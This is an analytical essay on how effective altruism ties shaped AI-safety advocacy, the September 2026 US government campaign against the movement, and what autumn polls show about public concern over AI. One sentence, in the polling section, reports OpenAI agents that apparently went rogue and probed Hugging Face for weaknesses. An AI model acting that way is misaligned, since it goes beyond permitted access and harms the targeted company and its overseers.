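Britain acted on warnings about AI even though their ties to effective altruism were publicly known. In 2023 the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, set up a taskforce on advanced AI and appointed Ian Hogarth to lead it. Hogarth was an investor in Anthropic and had written that the world must slow the race to "God-like AI". Paul Christiano was one of the taskforce's advisers. That September, Politico reported on the influence of effective altruists on Sunak's plans. At Sunak's summit at Bletchley Park in November, 28 countries and the European Union still signed a declaration that AI could cause serious and even catastrophic harm. The government turned the taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute, which the Labour Party kept after it won the 2024 election.

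However, the summit produced no binding rules and the institute depended on developers' cooperation, so AI companies had little reason to fund a campaign against the people involved. Effective altruism also had no clear place in British party politics. The British case shows that officials can know about the ties without rejecting the message, but it can't show how well the message would have done against determined opponents.

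The campaign group ControlAI, which warns openly about human extinction, has asked British politicians to support binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. Its founder, Andrea Miotti, came from an AI safety start-up. By its own count, the group had briefed more than 70 parliamentarians by May 2025, and by that December more than 100 had backed its call. These politicians heard a direct warning and endorsed it. But people who agree to a meeting are probably more open to the subject than those who ignore the invitation, and signing a statement carries much less political risk than voting for a law that companies oppose.

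RAND's influence on the Biden administration is a similar example. The Washington Examiner reports that Matheny, RAND's head, told an internal meeting in October 2023 that its analyses had informed new export controls and a major executive action on AI. He had reason to exaggerate RAND's influence, but he was speaking privately, and the executive order was issued that month.

The American testing institute also kept support in both parties after Trump took office. In May 2025 the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of a House committee on competition with China asked the Commerce Department to give the institute a larger role, so that it could help the country understand and prepare for China's progress in AI (House China Committee, 2025). The administration renamed the institute the following month but kept it open. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, again praised its research in a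 letter and said more of it would be good for American competitiveness (Budd, 2026).

These lawmakers changed both the messenger and the framing, so their support isn't evidence of which change helped. Possibly neither did, and they would have supported testing anyway because they worry about China. The British and American governments later removed "safety" from their institutes' names, and Britain replaced it with "security". This suggests that politicians thought the old label was a liability, or at least no longer useful.

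### Why the known cases are a biased sample

Most of these ties became news because somebody wanted to use them. Researching a think tank's donors takes time and money, and a company is most likely to pay for it when a proposal threatens its profits. Such proposals would be harder to pass even if nobody mentioned the ties. The progressive news site Common Dreams reports that Leading the Future, a political group that opposes AI regulation and receives money from executives at OpenAI, Palantir and Andreessen Horowitz, has raised $140 million. A group with that much money can defeat a bill without discrediting the people who wrote it.

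Comparing proposals with and without publicised ties can be misleading, as a made-up example shows. Suppose that organisations with ties to effective altruism back 100 proposals, of which 20 would be expensive for companies. Companies fight the expensive ones, so 15 of those 20 fail, compared with 20 of the other 80. Opponents publicise the ties in 16 of the expensive cases and in four of the others. Suppose also that the publicity has no effect. Of the 20 proposals with publicised ties, about 13 will fail, or 65%. Of the 80 without publicity, about 22 will fail, or 28%. Anyone who collected these cases would wrongly conclude that publicising the ties more than doubles the failure rate.

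Governments can also have strategic reasons. The Pentagon wanted unrestricted use of Claude before Hegseth said anything about effective altruism. Nolan and Forlini describe the administration's attacks in September 2026 as a way to discredit worry about AI before it leads to legislation, at a time when officials feared that a slowdown would help China and hurt the stock market. A president with those fears would probably oppose a slowdown no matter who proposed it.

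The bias can also run the other way, making ties look less harmful than they are. Opponents have little reason to attack a bill that is going to fail anyway, so ties may get the most publicity when a proposal has a good chance of passing. SB 1047 drew its fiercest criticism as it moved through the legislature. Publicised ties would then appear harmless, or even helpful, because the proposals were already likely to pass. Ties can also do damage that nobody reports, as when a senator's aide sees a funder's name and deletes an invitation. If most of the damage happens this way, very little of it will be visible in public disputes.

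An experiment could measure some of that hidden damage. A researcher could send legislators the same offer of a briefing on AI risk, and mention the organisation's effective altruist funding in a randomly chosen half of the letters. If 20% of legislators normally accept, detecting a fall to 15% would take about 900 letters in each half. Congress, with 535 voting members, is too small for this, but the experiment could use American state legislators, of whom there are more than 7,000.

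## The September 2026 campaign against effective altruism and the polls around it

Most voters never heard about the fellowships, grants and appointments that divided Washington from 2023. In September 2026, a few days after several heads of AI companies had called for a slowdown, the president and the Pentagon brought the argument to a national audience. Several polling organisations surveyed Americans about AI that month, so the episode looks like a natural experiment, in which events rather than a researcher determine who hears a message and when.

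### From Amodei's essay to the Pentagon's post

Warnings about AI preceded the campaign. In the second week of September, a researcher quit Anthropic and accused the company of "gambling with our lives", as Landymore (2026) reports in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*. Dario Amodei then published a long essay asking the leading American AI companies to cooperate on slowing down. The New York Times covered the essay on 12 September. Elon Musk and Sam Altman endorsed his proposal.

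Trump answered on Monday 14 September, telling Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, that "the robots will not be taking over" and "the whole thing is a hoax." On social media, according to Scribner, he likened fears of AI to his impeachments and to "Russiagate", his supporters' name for the claims that his 2016 campaign had worked with Russia.

By the next day the Defense Department had posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" and promised that the United States would remain "AI DOMINANT", and Emil Michael had told Fox News that a dystopian ideology was behind AI safety. David Sacks, who had left his post as White House AI czar but still advised Trump, repeated his charge about a "Doomer Industrial Complex" and argued that the regulation it wanted could handicap America against other countries.

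### Attacking the source of a warning

Trump's statement is at least partly about the risk. Calling fear of AI a hoax implies that AI will not escape human control, and events could prove him wrong. The comparison with Russiagate also blames his enemies for the fear, because his supporters remember that affair as something his enemies made up. The Pentagon's slogan does not address the risk, so someone could agree with it and still think that AI may kill everyone.

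Effective altruism was a convenient target. An attack on AI executives in general would have hit Musk, who had helped pay for Trump's 2024 campaign, and companies the administration wanted to see beat China. Hardly any voters knew what effective altruism was, so officials could describe it without contradicting what people already believed.

Opponents also used the movement's membership against it. Nolan and Forlini report that the movement is about 69% male and 75% white, with an average age of 32, and that its members' high level of education makes it easy to caricature as elitist. Some members have argued for open borders or believe that gender is a social construct, and people trying to discredit the movement have used both views in inflammatory posts. A voter who dislikes open borders learns from such a post that effective altruists disagree with her, but learns nothing about whether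 anyone can control an advanced AI system.

The label was a poor fit for the people who had given the warnings. Amodei has never identified as an effective altruist. The researcher who resigned was accusing his own employer, which is hard to reconcile with the older charge that Anthropic spreads fear to win favourable regulation.

Voters who can't check the technical claims have reason to ask who is making them. The leading companies might even profit from an agreed slowdown if it kept smaller rivals from catching up. But the officials talked mostly about ideology, and a word like "dystopian" doesn't help listeners judge how readily the source would give the same warning if AI were safe.

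### Critics who want regulation and defenders of the movement

Some critics of effective altruism, such as Williams and the AlgorithmWatch writers who dismiss longtermism, want the government to do more about AI. They share the Pentagon's distrust of effective altruists but would reject its policy.

Their criticism may reach people whom the Pentagon's can't. Democrats have no partisan reason to believe Emil Michael, but they may well believe a writer who says that effective altruists are too friendly with Silicon Valley. Unlike the Pentagon, though, such a writer lets readers distrust effective altruists and still worry about AI. If many did, trust in effective altruists would fall while support for regulating AI stayed the same or rose.

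The philosopher Peter Singer defended the movement against its critics. A defence like this can win sympathy for effective altruists, but it keeps the debate on them rather than on AI. Even a reader who is completely persuaded by it has no new reason to think AI is dangerous.

Speakers can instead ignore the attack and keep talking about AI, as Anthropic did in February when Pete Hegseth mocked its "defective altruism". This avoids a quarrel about philosophy, but it lets opponents describe the movement unchallenged to people hearing its name for the first time. No published experiment seems to have compared the two responses. The better choice probably depends on whether the speaker wants to protect the movement or get a law passed.

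### What the autumn polls asked

Politico's poll appeared first, on 16 September. The London firm Public First surveyed 2,064 adults online, and The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) gives the dates and the split between 2024 Trump and Harris voters. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans* (2026) followed on 18 September. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) describes a poll for the Economist that began the same day.

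AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, interviewed 2,140 adults late in the month. Labow (2026) presents the results in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) came out on 30 September. Quinnipiac had also surveyed 1,397 adults in March for an earlier report of the same name, so readers can compare some answers from before and after the attacks.

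| Poll | Interviews | Question, in brief | All adults | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | 19–23 March | AI will do more harm than good in your day-to-day life | 55% | 59% | 52% |
| Politico | 13–15 September | At least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% | 70% (Harris voters) | 60% (Trump voters) |
| CBS News | Published 18 September | Worried that AI models will act on their own to harm people | Most | – | – |
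| Economist/YouGov | 18–21 September | The risks of AI are very serious | – | 53% | 29% |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | AI is developing too fast | 64% | 76% | 54% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 30 September | Concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% | – | – |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 30 September | AI will do more harm than good in your day-to-day life | 53% | – | – |
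| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 30 September | Little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies | 74% | – | – |

The answers depend heavily on the options each poll offered. Politico's respondents could say that AI is good enough and development should pause, or that companies should keep building; 48% chose the pause and 31% chose to continue. Quinnipiac offered four options, and only 30% wanted to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, while 47% preferred to slow down. CBS also found that most people wanted to slow AI rather than stop it. Some of Politico's 48% would presumably have chosen a slowdown if the poll had offered one.

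The same problem affects questions about the parties. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), voters trusted Democrats over Republicans on AI by 42% to 29%. AP-NORC found Democrats ahead by only 23% to 21%, with 39% trusting neither party. Quinnipiac counted "no difference" only when people volunteered it, and 13% did. It also interviewed registered voters rather than all adults. The two polls came within days of each other, so a change in public opinion does not explain why Democrats led by 13 points in one and two in the other.

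Among those polled, 73% were concerned about human survival and 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, so at least 47% held both views. About half of Politico's respondents thought AI leaders who warn of extinction really believe it, and 26% thought the warnings were marketing. So a large part of the public seems to think AI leaders are sincere about the danger without trusting them. An official who shows that an AI executive is untrustworthy will tell most Americans something they already believe.

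Effective altruists worry especially about AI systems that act on their own. Quinnipiac found that 52% of people worry more about humans using AI to do harm, while 33% worry more about autonomous AI. Dislike of the movement could therefore reduce support for the argument about AI takeover without affecting most public concern about AI.

### Whether concern grew after the attacks

On 23 September, Nolan and Forlini wrote in Fortune that anti-AI sentiment "seems to have *grown*" since the administration began its campaign, and cited Politico's 63%. The Politico poll can't support this, because a single measurement can't show growth. Public First also began its interviews on Sunday 13 September, the day before Trump called the whole thing a hoax, and finished on Tuesday 15 September. Some people therefore answered before the attacks had started, and the rest had at most about two days to hear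 of them.

Politico's 63% is not comparable with the 27% found in an older poll, so the two figures don't show an enormous rise in three months. The Argument magazine surveyed 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June, and Jain (2026) reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct. In Politico's poll, 26 of the 63 points came from people who called the risk "moderate". Only 37% called it "significant" or "almost certain", and someone can reasonably describe a one-in-five risk of extinction as significant without thinking extinction likely.

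Quinnipiac provides a better test, because it asked adults the same question about day-to-day harm three times. In April 2025, 44% expected AI to do more harm than good, compared with 55% in March 2026 and 53% in September. If the September sample was about as big as the one in March, the margin of error on the change is nearly five points, so the two-point fall could easily be due to chance. Most of the rise in this figure came at least six months before the attacks.

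Other surveys also found worry increasing before September. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) describes several years of rising concern, based on a Pew survey from June. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 65% of Americans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI in February and March, and 68% thought so in June and July, a difference small enough to be chance.

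Fortune's suggestion may still be right. Fear for human survival can rise while expectations about daily life stay flat, and YouGov's headline from the week after the attacks was that concerns "are rising quickly". However, three AI executives had recently called publicly for a slowdown, and their warnings are a simpler explanation for any increase in worry that week than a backlash against a Pentagon post.

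### Republican opinion before and after

If the attacks worked as a party cue, Republicans should have become less worried, or at least their worry should have grown less than everyone else's. Earlier research gives some reason to expect this, because it found that party cues move people more on issues they consider unimportant. Only 6% of The Argument's respondents named AI as one of their top two issues. Officials were also addressing a question on which many Republicans had no settled view. In March, 56% of Republicans told Quinnipiac they didn't know enough to say whether the people leading AI development represented their interests, compared with 42% of Democrats.

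No published polls seem to have asked Republicans the same question about AI catastrophe shortly before and shortly after 14 September. The closest comparison is between two questions about strong concern. Quinnipiac asked in March how concerned people were about AI, and YouGov, in a poll for the Economist that began four days after Trump's remarks, asked how serious the risks of AI were.

| | Very concerned about AI (March) | Risks of AI very serious (18–21 September) |
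|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 49% | 53% |
| Independents | 42% | 45% |
| Republicans | 28% | 29% |

The pattern is nearly the same. The questions and polling methods differ, so changes of a few points aren't meaningful, but a collapse in Republican concern would probably have been visible. The gap between the parties already existed in March. YouGov's figures on the end of humanity, which were public by 15 September, also show that liberals began moving away from conservatives in 2023, well before the Pentagon's slogan.

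In September, Politico found a gap of 10 points between the parties and the Economist's poll found one of 24. The difference is probably due to which answers each pollster counted, not to a sudden split between the parties. Politico counted everyone who saw at least a moderate risk, while the Economist figure covers only the strongest answer. In Quinnipiac's March survey, Democrats were 21 points more likely than Republicans to be "very concerned", but only 11 points more likely to be at least "somewhat concerned". But at the extreme end of Politico's scale, the 17% who were "almost certain" that AI could wipe out humanity were evenly divided between Trump and Harris voters.

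Many Republicans evidently disagreed with the president. While he was calling the danger a hoax, 60% of his voters saw at least a moderate risk. They also leaned towards a pause by 44% to 40%, but this is close to a tie because the sample included perhaps 700 Trump voters. Two weeks later, 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast, and Labow found that large majorities in both parties wanted the government to make human control of AI a priority. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that 67% of all adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI.

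The attacks may not have had much trust to destroy. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) recounts that warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei had failed to convince conservatives in an earlier round of dial tests, the first that summer. A conservative who fears AI because of a hacking incident or a lost job isn't relying on those three men, so discrediting them shouldn't change her mind.

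These polls rule out only a large effect. If about 750 of AP-NORC's respondents were Republicans, Republican concern would have to fall by about ten points or more for a second poll of the same kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. A drop of four or five points could matter in Congress, but polls of this size usually wouldn't detect it.

### Why the polls cannot isolate the effect of the attacks

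The warnings and the attacks reached the public within the same week and should have pushed opinion in opposite directions. If, for example, the warnings raised concern by eight points in both parties and the attacks then lowered it by five points among Republicans, Republican concern would still have risen by three points. A journalist who saw that rise would conclude that the campaign had failed or backfired, although it had cancelled more than half of the warnings' effect.

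Comparing the parties would help in this example, because Democratic concern would have risen by eight points and Republican concern by three, and the five-point difference would be the effect of the attacks. But Democrats heard Trump too, and some may have become more worried because he told them not to be. If that added three points, Democratic concern would have risen by 11, eight more than Republican concern, and the attacks would seem to have lowered Republican concern by eight points instead of five. Republicans might also have responded less to the warnings in the first place, as conservatives did in the dial tests, which would widen the gap between the parties without any attack.

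Britain might be a better comparison, because people there could hear the same warnings but Trump doesn't lead one of their parties. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* links its findings to that week's series of warnings. A question asked in both countries before and after would show whether worry about AI had grown less among American Republicans than among Britons. Differences in news coverage could still explain some of any gap.

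News about rogue AI agents at the time could have offset some of the damage from the attacks, because similar incidents had impressed conservatives in focus groups that August. On the day The Express Tribune reported Politico's results, it also carried a story about OpenAI agents that had gone rogue and probed the AI company Hugging Face for weaknesses two months before a major hack. The Quinnipiac University Poll introduced its findings by mentioning recent warnings about rogue agents.

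Politico's data could give a rough answer, because Public First interviewed people before and after Trump's remarks. A researcher could compare Trump voters who answered on Sunday with those who answered on Tuesday. With about 230 Trump voters on each day, the comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 13 points. People who answer surveys on a Sunday may also differ from those who answer on a working day. The comparison would still be better evidence than one between two polls with different questions, because everyone was asked the same questions within three days.

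The biggest gap in these polls is that their main results concern AI, its makers and the two parties, not effective altruism. The results also don't separate respondents who had seen the Pentagon's post from those who hadn't. Asking people whether they had seen it would help only a little, because those who follow the Pentagon on X probably differ from everyone else in many ways. A pollster could have learned much more that week by showing the post to a random half of the sample before asking everyone about human survival.

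### Trump's later statements on guardrails

Trump's tone changed within three weeks. On 4 October, the Washington Examiner reported, he announced an AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. Bloomberg reported that on 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" need careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

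His view of the danger had changed more than his view of the remedy. He now accepted that the danger needed careful management and so was not a hoax, but he still opposed the strict rules that many of the people he had mocked wanted. This position is easier to defend to voters than calling the danger a hoax. International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) reports that 81% of Americans put safety ahead of staying at the forefront of AI innovation, while 14% put innovation first. Quinnipiac also found that 86% would make companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development.

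The midterm elections were a plausible reason for the change. In a late September Quinnipiac poll, 71% of registered voters said they preferred candidates who support stricter guardrails on AI. But Trump may also have learned something from his intelligence officials or wanted to reassure foreign governments. The dates fit all three explanations.

The change makes the September attacks even harder to study. Republicans who follow Trump's lead heard in September that the danger was invented and in November that guardrails were acceptable. If Republican concern dipped after the first statement and recovered after the second, a poll taken in December would show neither shift.

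## Attempts to separate AI risk from the movements

Long before the Pentagon's post, people who warn about AI had tried to weaken the association between their warnings and the movements many of those warnings came from. They renamed organisations, dropped longtermism from their arguments, recruited signatories from outside the movements and worked with people who despise transhumanism. None of these attempts had a control group, so later events are weak evidence of what each achieved.

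### New names

In January 2013 the Singularity Institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It dropped the old name partly because of its transhumanist associations and partly to avoid confusion with Singularity University, a Silicon Valley training company that had just bought the institute's annual conference, the Singularity Summit. In *Effective Altruism*, a University of Antwerp working paper, Gleiberman (2023) describes a wider change of vocabulary, in which writers replaced "the Singularity" with "intelligence explosion" and "artificial general intelligence" to distance themselves from the fringe rhetoric of the early believers.

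Within two years of MIRI's name change, much more eminent people were issuing similar warnings, and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had become a bestseller. The new name may have made MIRI easier to cite, but AI was also improving quickly, and Google's purchase of DeepMind in January 2014 gave journalists a better reason to take the subject seriously.

Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It wanted to raise money from donors beyond the couple who had provided most of its funds, so image was not the only reason for the change. The new name did not visibly protect AI safety. Effective altruism itself had kept its name, and the administration attacked it ten months later.

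A group that changes its name can't control what others call it. In *EA Safety*, Rao (2026), a blogger who has had friends among the rationalists for almost 20 years, calls their whole community the "EA formation". New conduct can also remind readers of an old association, such as effective altruism's tie to FTX. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) reports that Manifund, a fundraising body in the movement, hired Caroline Ellison, who had run Bankman-Fried's trading firm and was convicted of fraud.

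Renaming these organisations probably helps least with journalists, officials and paid opponents, the people who matter most. They are the most likely to know the old name, and any who don't can easily look it up. Almost no voters had heard of the organisations, so there were few bad impressions to correct.

### Warning of extinction without longtermism

In 2022 Scott Alexander, a blogger popular with rationalists and effective altruists, urged them to talk about existential risk instead of longtermism. He argued that most people don't need a theory about future generations to want to stay alive. He also thought that longtermism rarely leads to different practical steps than careful concern for people living now.

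Claire Zabel, who had led the Open Philanthropy team that funded the growth of the longtermist part of effective altruism, made a longer case in 2023. She worried that the movement was losing capable people who found its ideas too utilitarian or philosophical. She also argued that longtermism made the problem sound distant, which was misleading if dangerous AI was coming soon. People may have needed longtermism to care about AI risk ten years earlier, when dangerous AI seemed far away, but progress in AI had since made the direct argument much more believable.

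Zabel also thought it slightly dishonest to introduce newcomers to a broad movement for doing good while expecting them to end up working on one cause. She conceded that a large share of the people doing valuable work on existential risk had come through effective altruism, and that she knew of few drawn in by the direct argument alone. She therefore proposed a medium-sized shift in recruitment for a few years and wanted to keep the older terms wherever they were accurate.

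Some effective altruists doubted that fear for oneself could replace concern for others as a reason to act on AI risk. One of them estimated what a person could achieve by choosing a career in the field. The estimate assumed that AI has a 10% chance of causing extinction this century, that the whole field can cut that risk by a tenth, and that one researcher does a ten-thousandth of the field's work. That researcher would lower the chance of extinction by one in a million. With 8 billion people alive, this saves 8,000 lives in expectation, without counting future generations. But the researcher's own chance of dying also falls by only one in a million, which is a poor reason to choose a career. Fear for one's family is still reason enough for a voter to support a safety law, because doing so takes almost no effort.

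William MacAskill replied to Alexander that the movement should promote both longtermism and existential risk and see which caught on. Similar audiences can react very differently, and he thought it easy to misjudge them without testing. He cited message tests in which the two did about equally well with educated people. He added that many people hated the idea of AI risk and saw it as a tech-industry obsession or a doomsday cult.

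His deeper objection was that campaigners should promote their goals and not just a means to them. People who give up beef for their health may eat more chicken, which is worse for animals because it takes many more chickens to provide the same amount of meat. Likewise, someone who learns that AI will soon be extremely powerful, but doesn't care about later generations, may decide that a chance at immortality is worth a small risk of extinction and become an accelerationist.

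MacAskill's evidence about messages has weakened, since longtermism was the least popular idea in Rethink Priorities' 2024 pilots. One reader also pointed out that even in the tests he cited, two of the three best messages were mainly about risk. His argument about goals has held up better, because people who agree that AI could kill everyone can still disagree about what to do once that danger has passed.

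Many warnings about AI risk now make no appeal to longtermism. For example, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem*, MIRI's introduction to the subject, write that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction". But AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) still connects concern about long-term risks with longtermism.

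### Signatories from outside the movements

The one-sentence extinction statement of May 2023 didn't mention future generations either, and it was persuasive mainly because of who signed it. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever, whom Bensinger and colleagues call the three most cited living scientists in AI. Hinton clearly didn't come to AI through the extropian mailing list.

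Britain held its AI summit within six months of the statement, but the statement was not the only reason for it. Rishi Sunak had met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind a few days before the statement appeared, and ChatGPT had been in the news all year.

The same company heads also signed the statement, which gave critics a different reason to distrust the warning, as advertising or a bid for regulatory capture. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, responds by citing a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences, most of them academics without company ties. More than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, and 72% wanted safety research to have higher priority. Worried researchers may have been more likely to respond, but company heads are clearly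 not the only people with this concern.

Alexander also points out that these executives gave the same warnings before they had AI companies. This is good evidence against a profit motive, but it does not reassure someone who suspects an ideological one, because it confirms that the executives' beliefs predate their companies.

The October 2025 statement on superintelligence avoided the problem of corporate ties, since none of the heads of the leading AI companies signed it. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. Hinton and Bengio signed again, alongside Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser.

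The Future of Life Institute, one of the groups that Jaan Tallinn co-founded, organised the statement. A critic could therefore still trace it to the same network of people, but would have to explain why Beck and Rice had signed. More than a year later, no major government had imposed the ban, and officials in Washington were still blaming effective altruists for the fear of AI. The wide range of signatories didn't stop that attack, though it may have made it less convincing to people who knew about the list. There seems to be no polling on this.

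### Allies who oppose transhumanism

Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist, also signed the 2025 statement. Joe Allen, who covers transhumanism for Bannon's programme *War Room*, attacks the movement in his 2023 book *Dark Aeon*. Both men associate transhumanism with the AI companies rather than with the people who warn about AI risk. They oppose advanced AI partly because they think its makers want to replace human beings or turn them into something else.

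The effect of an association with transhumanism should depend on who is associated with it. One of Bannon's listeners should find a warning about OpenAI more believable after learning that Sam Altman signed up with a brain-preservation company, and less believable after learning that the person giving the warning is a transhumanist. A listener who learns that transhumanists are on both sides could distrust everyone involved, or conclude that even the enthusiasts are frightened.

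During the 2022 debate over longtermism, a psychology professor warned effective altruists that exotic visions of a post-human future would alienate religious and political traditionalists. He thought some traditionalists might prefer a nuclear Armageddon followed by heaven to a "godless, soulless machine world", and would have little reason to save a future made up of such machines.

Pope Leo XIV objects to parts of that future on religious grounds, but without Bannon's hostility to the industry. His first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), is about protecting the human person in the age of AI. According to Catholic World News, he told AI scientists in October 2026 that granting rights or legal personhood to AI systems could obscure human responsibility, and that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight. A Catholic can accept these positions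 without estimating the odds of extinction. Democrats can use religious arguments too. Governor Wes Moore of Maryland cited Genesis to argue that God gave dominion over the Earth to humanity, "not to robots, not to agents" (Mills, 2026, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*).

Bannon was part of the coalition that fought a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws in 2025, and the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to one. This is the clearest case of such an alliance winning. But much of the argument was about children, artists and the rights of states, so the vote is weak evidence of how senators saw the risk of extinction.

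Bannon also praised *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 bestseller by Yudkowsky and Soares. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) reports that Bengio and the television host Whoopi Goldberg praised it too. Representative Brad Sherman, a Democrat, held the book up in Congress. Yudkowsky's history as a transhumanist evidently didn't put off Bannon, the most prominent opponent of transhumanism on the American right. But the book was useful to Bannon, and his followers may be less willing to overlook that history.

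These allies agree for now because they all want to stop superintelligence. If engineers learned to make it safe, MIRI would lose its main reason for a halt. Allen would still have as much reason to object, because a safe machine that transforms humanity is close to what he fears.

### The charge of concealment

Some critics think these changes of name and argument hide the movements' real aims. Gleiberman calls effective altruism "a Trojan horse for transhumanism" and dates the strategy to around 2000. By then, the extropians' libertarianism had become a liability for transhumanists who wanted academics and officials to take them seriously. In 2002 James Hughes, a sociologist in the movement, advised it to reject its "elitist anarcho-capitalist roots" and support government action to make the new technologies safe and available to everyone.

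According to Gleiberman, transhumanists then made their case in two ways. They presented their projects as charity, as when the Singularity Institute told donors in 2002 that the Singularity would do the most good for a given amount of money. More successfully, they also stressed the dangers of the technologies they wanted. Gleiberman calls this second approach "inoculation", which means admitting a project's flaws in advance to protect it from attack.

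These documents are good evidence that some transhumanists wanted a more respectable image, but not that their concern about safety was a pretext. An important text for Gleiberman is a 2003 paper in which Bostrom calculates that settling the local supercluster of galaxies one second sooner would allow more than 10^29 additional lives. Bostrom nevertheless concludes that safety matters more than speed. If a settled universe could last a billion years, a delay of 10 million years would lose about 1% of its value, and raising the chance of getting there by one percentage point would gain about as much. Someone who believes this should accept an extremely long pause in exchange for a little more safety, so MIRI's call for a halt can be explained without a hidden motive. The charge of pretext is harder to dismiss against people who warn about a technology while building it.

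Torres (2022), in *Selling "longtermism"*, makes a narrower accusation with better evidence. In 2019 MacAskill compared two definitions of longtermism. Under the stronger one, we should care most about long-run outcomes, a view he thought "probably right". But he came to favour a weaker definition, under which we should be particularly concerned about those outcomes, partly because it would appeal to policymakers and the wider public.

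Torres also observes that MacAskill's 2022 book for general readers, *What We Owe the Future*, hardly discusses digital people. A year earlier, MacAskill had co-written a paper estimating that about 10^45 of them could live in the Milky Way. When a Reddit user asked about the omission, MacAskill said he had run out of space. Torres guesses that the real reason was that MacAskill feared the idea would sound too strange.

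MacAskill explained his choice of definition on a public website and published the estimate under his own name. But few readers of a popular book look up the author's forum posts, so they could easily underestimate how far his views go. Everyone who writes for the public leaves things out, but an omission becomes misleading when the missing information would change how readers judge the proposal. Leaving out digital people would matter little in a proposal for testing AI systems, but a great deal in a plan for what should happen after superintelligence.

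The same charge now comes from the right. In *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings*, published in September, Sankar (2026) called effective altruism "the unseen force driving AI safety discourse" and wrote that Americans deserved to know about it. Sankar is an executive at Palantir, which sells AI software to the military, so he has an interest in the outcome. Still, calling the movement "unseen" would have been less persuasive if every organisation it funded had disclosed the funding on its first page.

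An undisclosed tie can damage trust more than an open one. Suppose a congressional aide thinks there is a 20% chance that a think tank has a hidden agenda. She also assumes that 60% of groups with such an agenda would fail to disclose their main funder, compared with 15% of honest groups, which might be careless. If she discovers that the think tank did not disclose its funder, her estimate should rise from 20% to 50%. If the think tank names the funder at the start, her estimate should fall to about 11%.

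A group can still benefit from hiding a tie if nobody finds out. If, for example, an open tie lowers a group's support by 3 points and an exposed secret lowers it by 12, secrecy loses less support on average whenever the chance of exposure is below 25%. No experiment has measured these losses for AI safety groups. But well-funded opponents are searching through grant records, so the chance of exposure is probably well above 25% for any influential group.

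### Saying plainly what one believes

In a 2025 post on LessWrong, Nate Soares argued that people who fear AI should say so openly and without embarrassment, even if they work in policy. He reasoned that listeners take cues from how a speaker seems to feel about a claim, so they are more likely to treat extinction as an obvious and serious danger if the speaker does, and an apology for mentioning it teaches them that the belief is embarrassing. He thought people could be tactful without hiding their conclusion.

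The success of his book suggests that a blunt title doesn't prevent a warning from reaching prominent people. It doesn't show that bluntness was the reason, especially as AI was improving fast when the book came out. His advice also conflicts with the tests in which messages about extinction did worse than messages about jobs or children. But those tests compared written messages, and his claim is mainly about the speaker's manner. A researcher could test it by having an actor deliver the same warning to two randomly assigned groups, confidently to one and with nervous qualifications to the other.

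Soares's advice is about the danger of AI, but the argument for it also applies to ties with the movements. A speaker who mentions effective altruist funding in passing gives the listener less reason to think it shameful than one who admits it only when asked. MacAskill had moved in this direction too in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, where he complained that the movement had been too preoccupied with public relations since FTX collapsed.

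### Anthropic's distance from effective altruism

Anthropic's leaders have distanced themselves from effective altruism. In March 2025, Daniela Amodei told *Wired* that she was no expert on it, did not identify with the term and thought the term was a bit outdated.

The denial persuaded few people who knew the company's history. A critic on the EA Forum soon accused Anthropic of not being honest about the connection. *Suicidal Compassion* (Hendrycks, 2026) lists some of the ties: Daniela Amodei is married to Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded two of the movement's central organisations and now works at Anthropic, and Dario Amodei shared a house with him in 2016. *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (Torres, 2026) calls the company "basically an EA organization". Pete Hegseth also ignored the denial when he accused Anthropic of hiding behind the movement's rhetoric.

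Her statement may be true, since a person can marry an effective altruist without being one. But it addressed only what she calls herself, while critics wanted to know who had shaped the company and who would profit from it. Because she denied the label without describing the company's connections to the movement, those connections looked like something critics had uncovered. A fuller answer would have listed them and explained where Anthropic disagrees with the movement.

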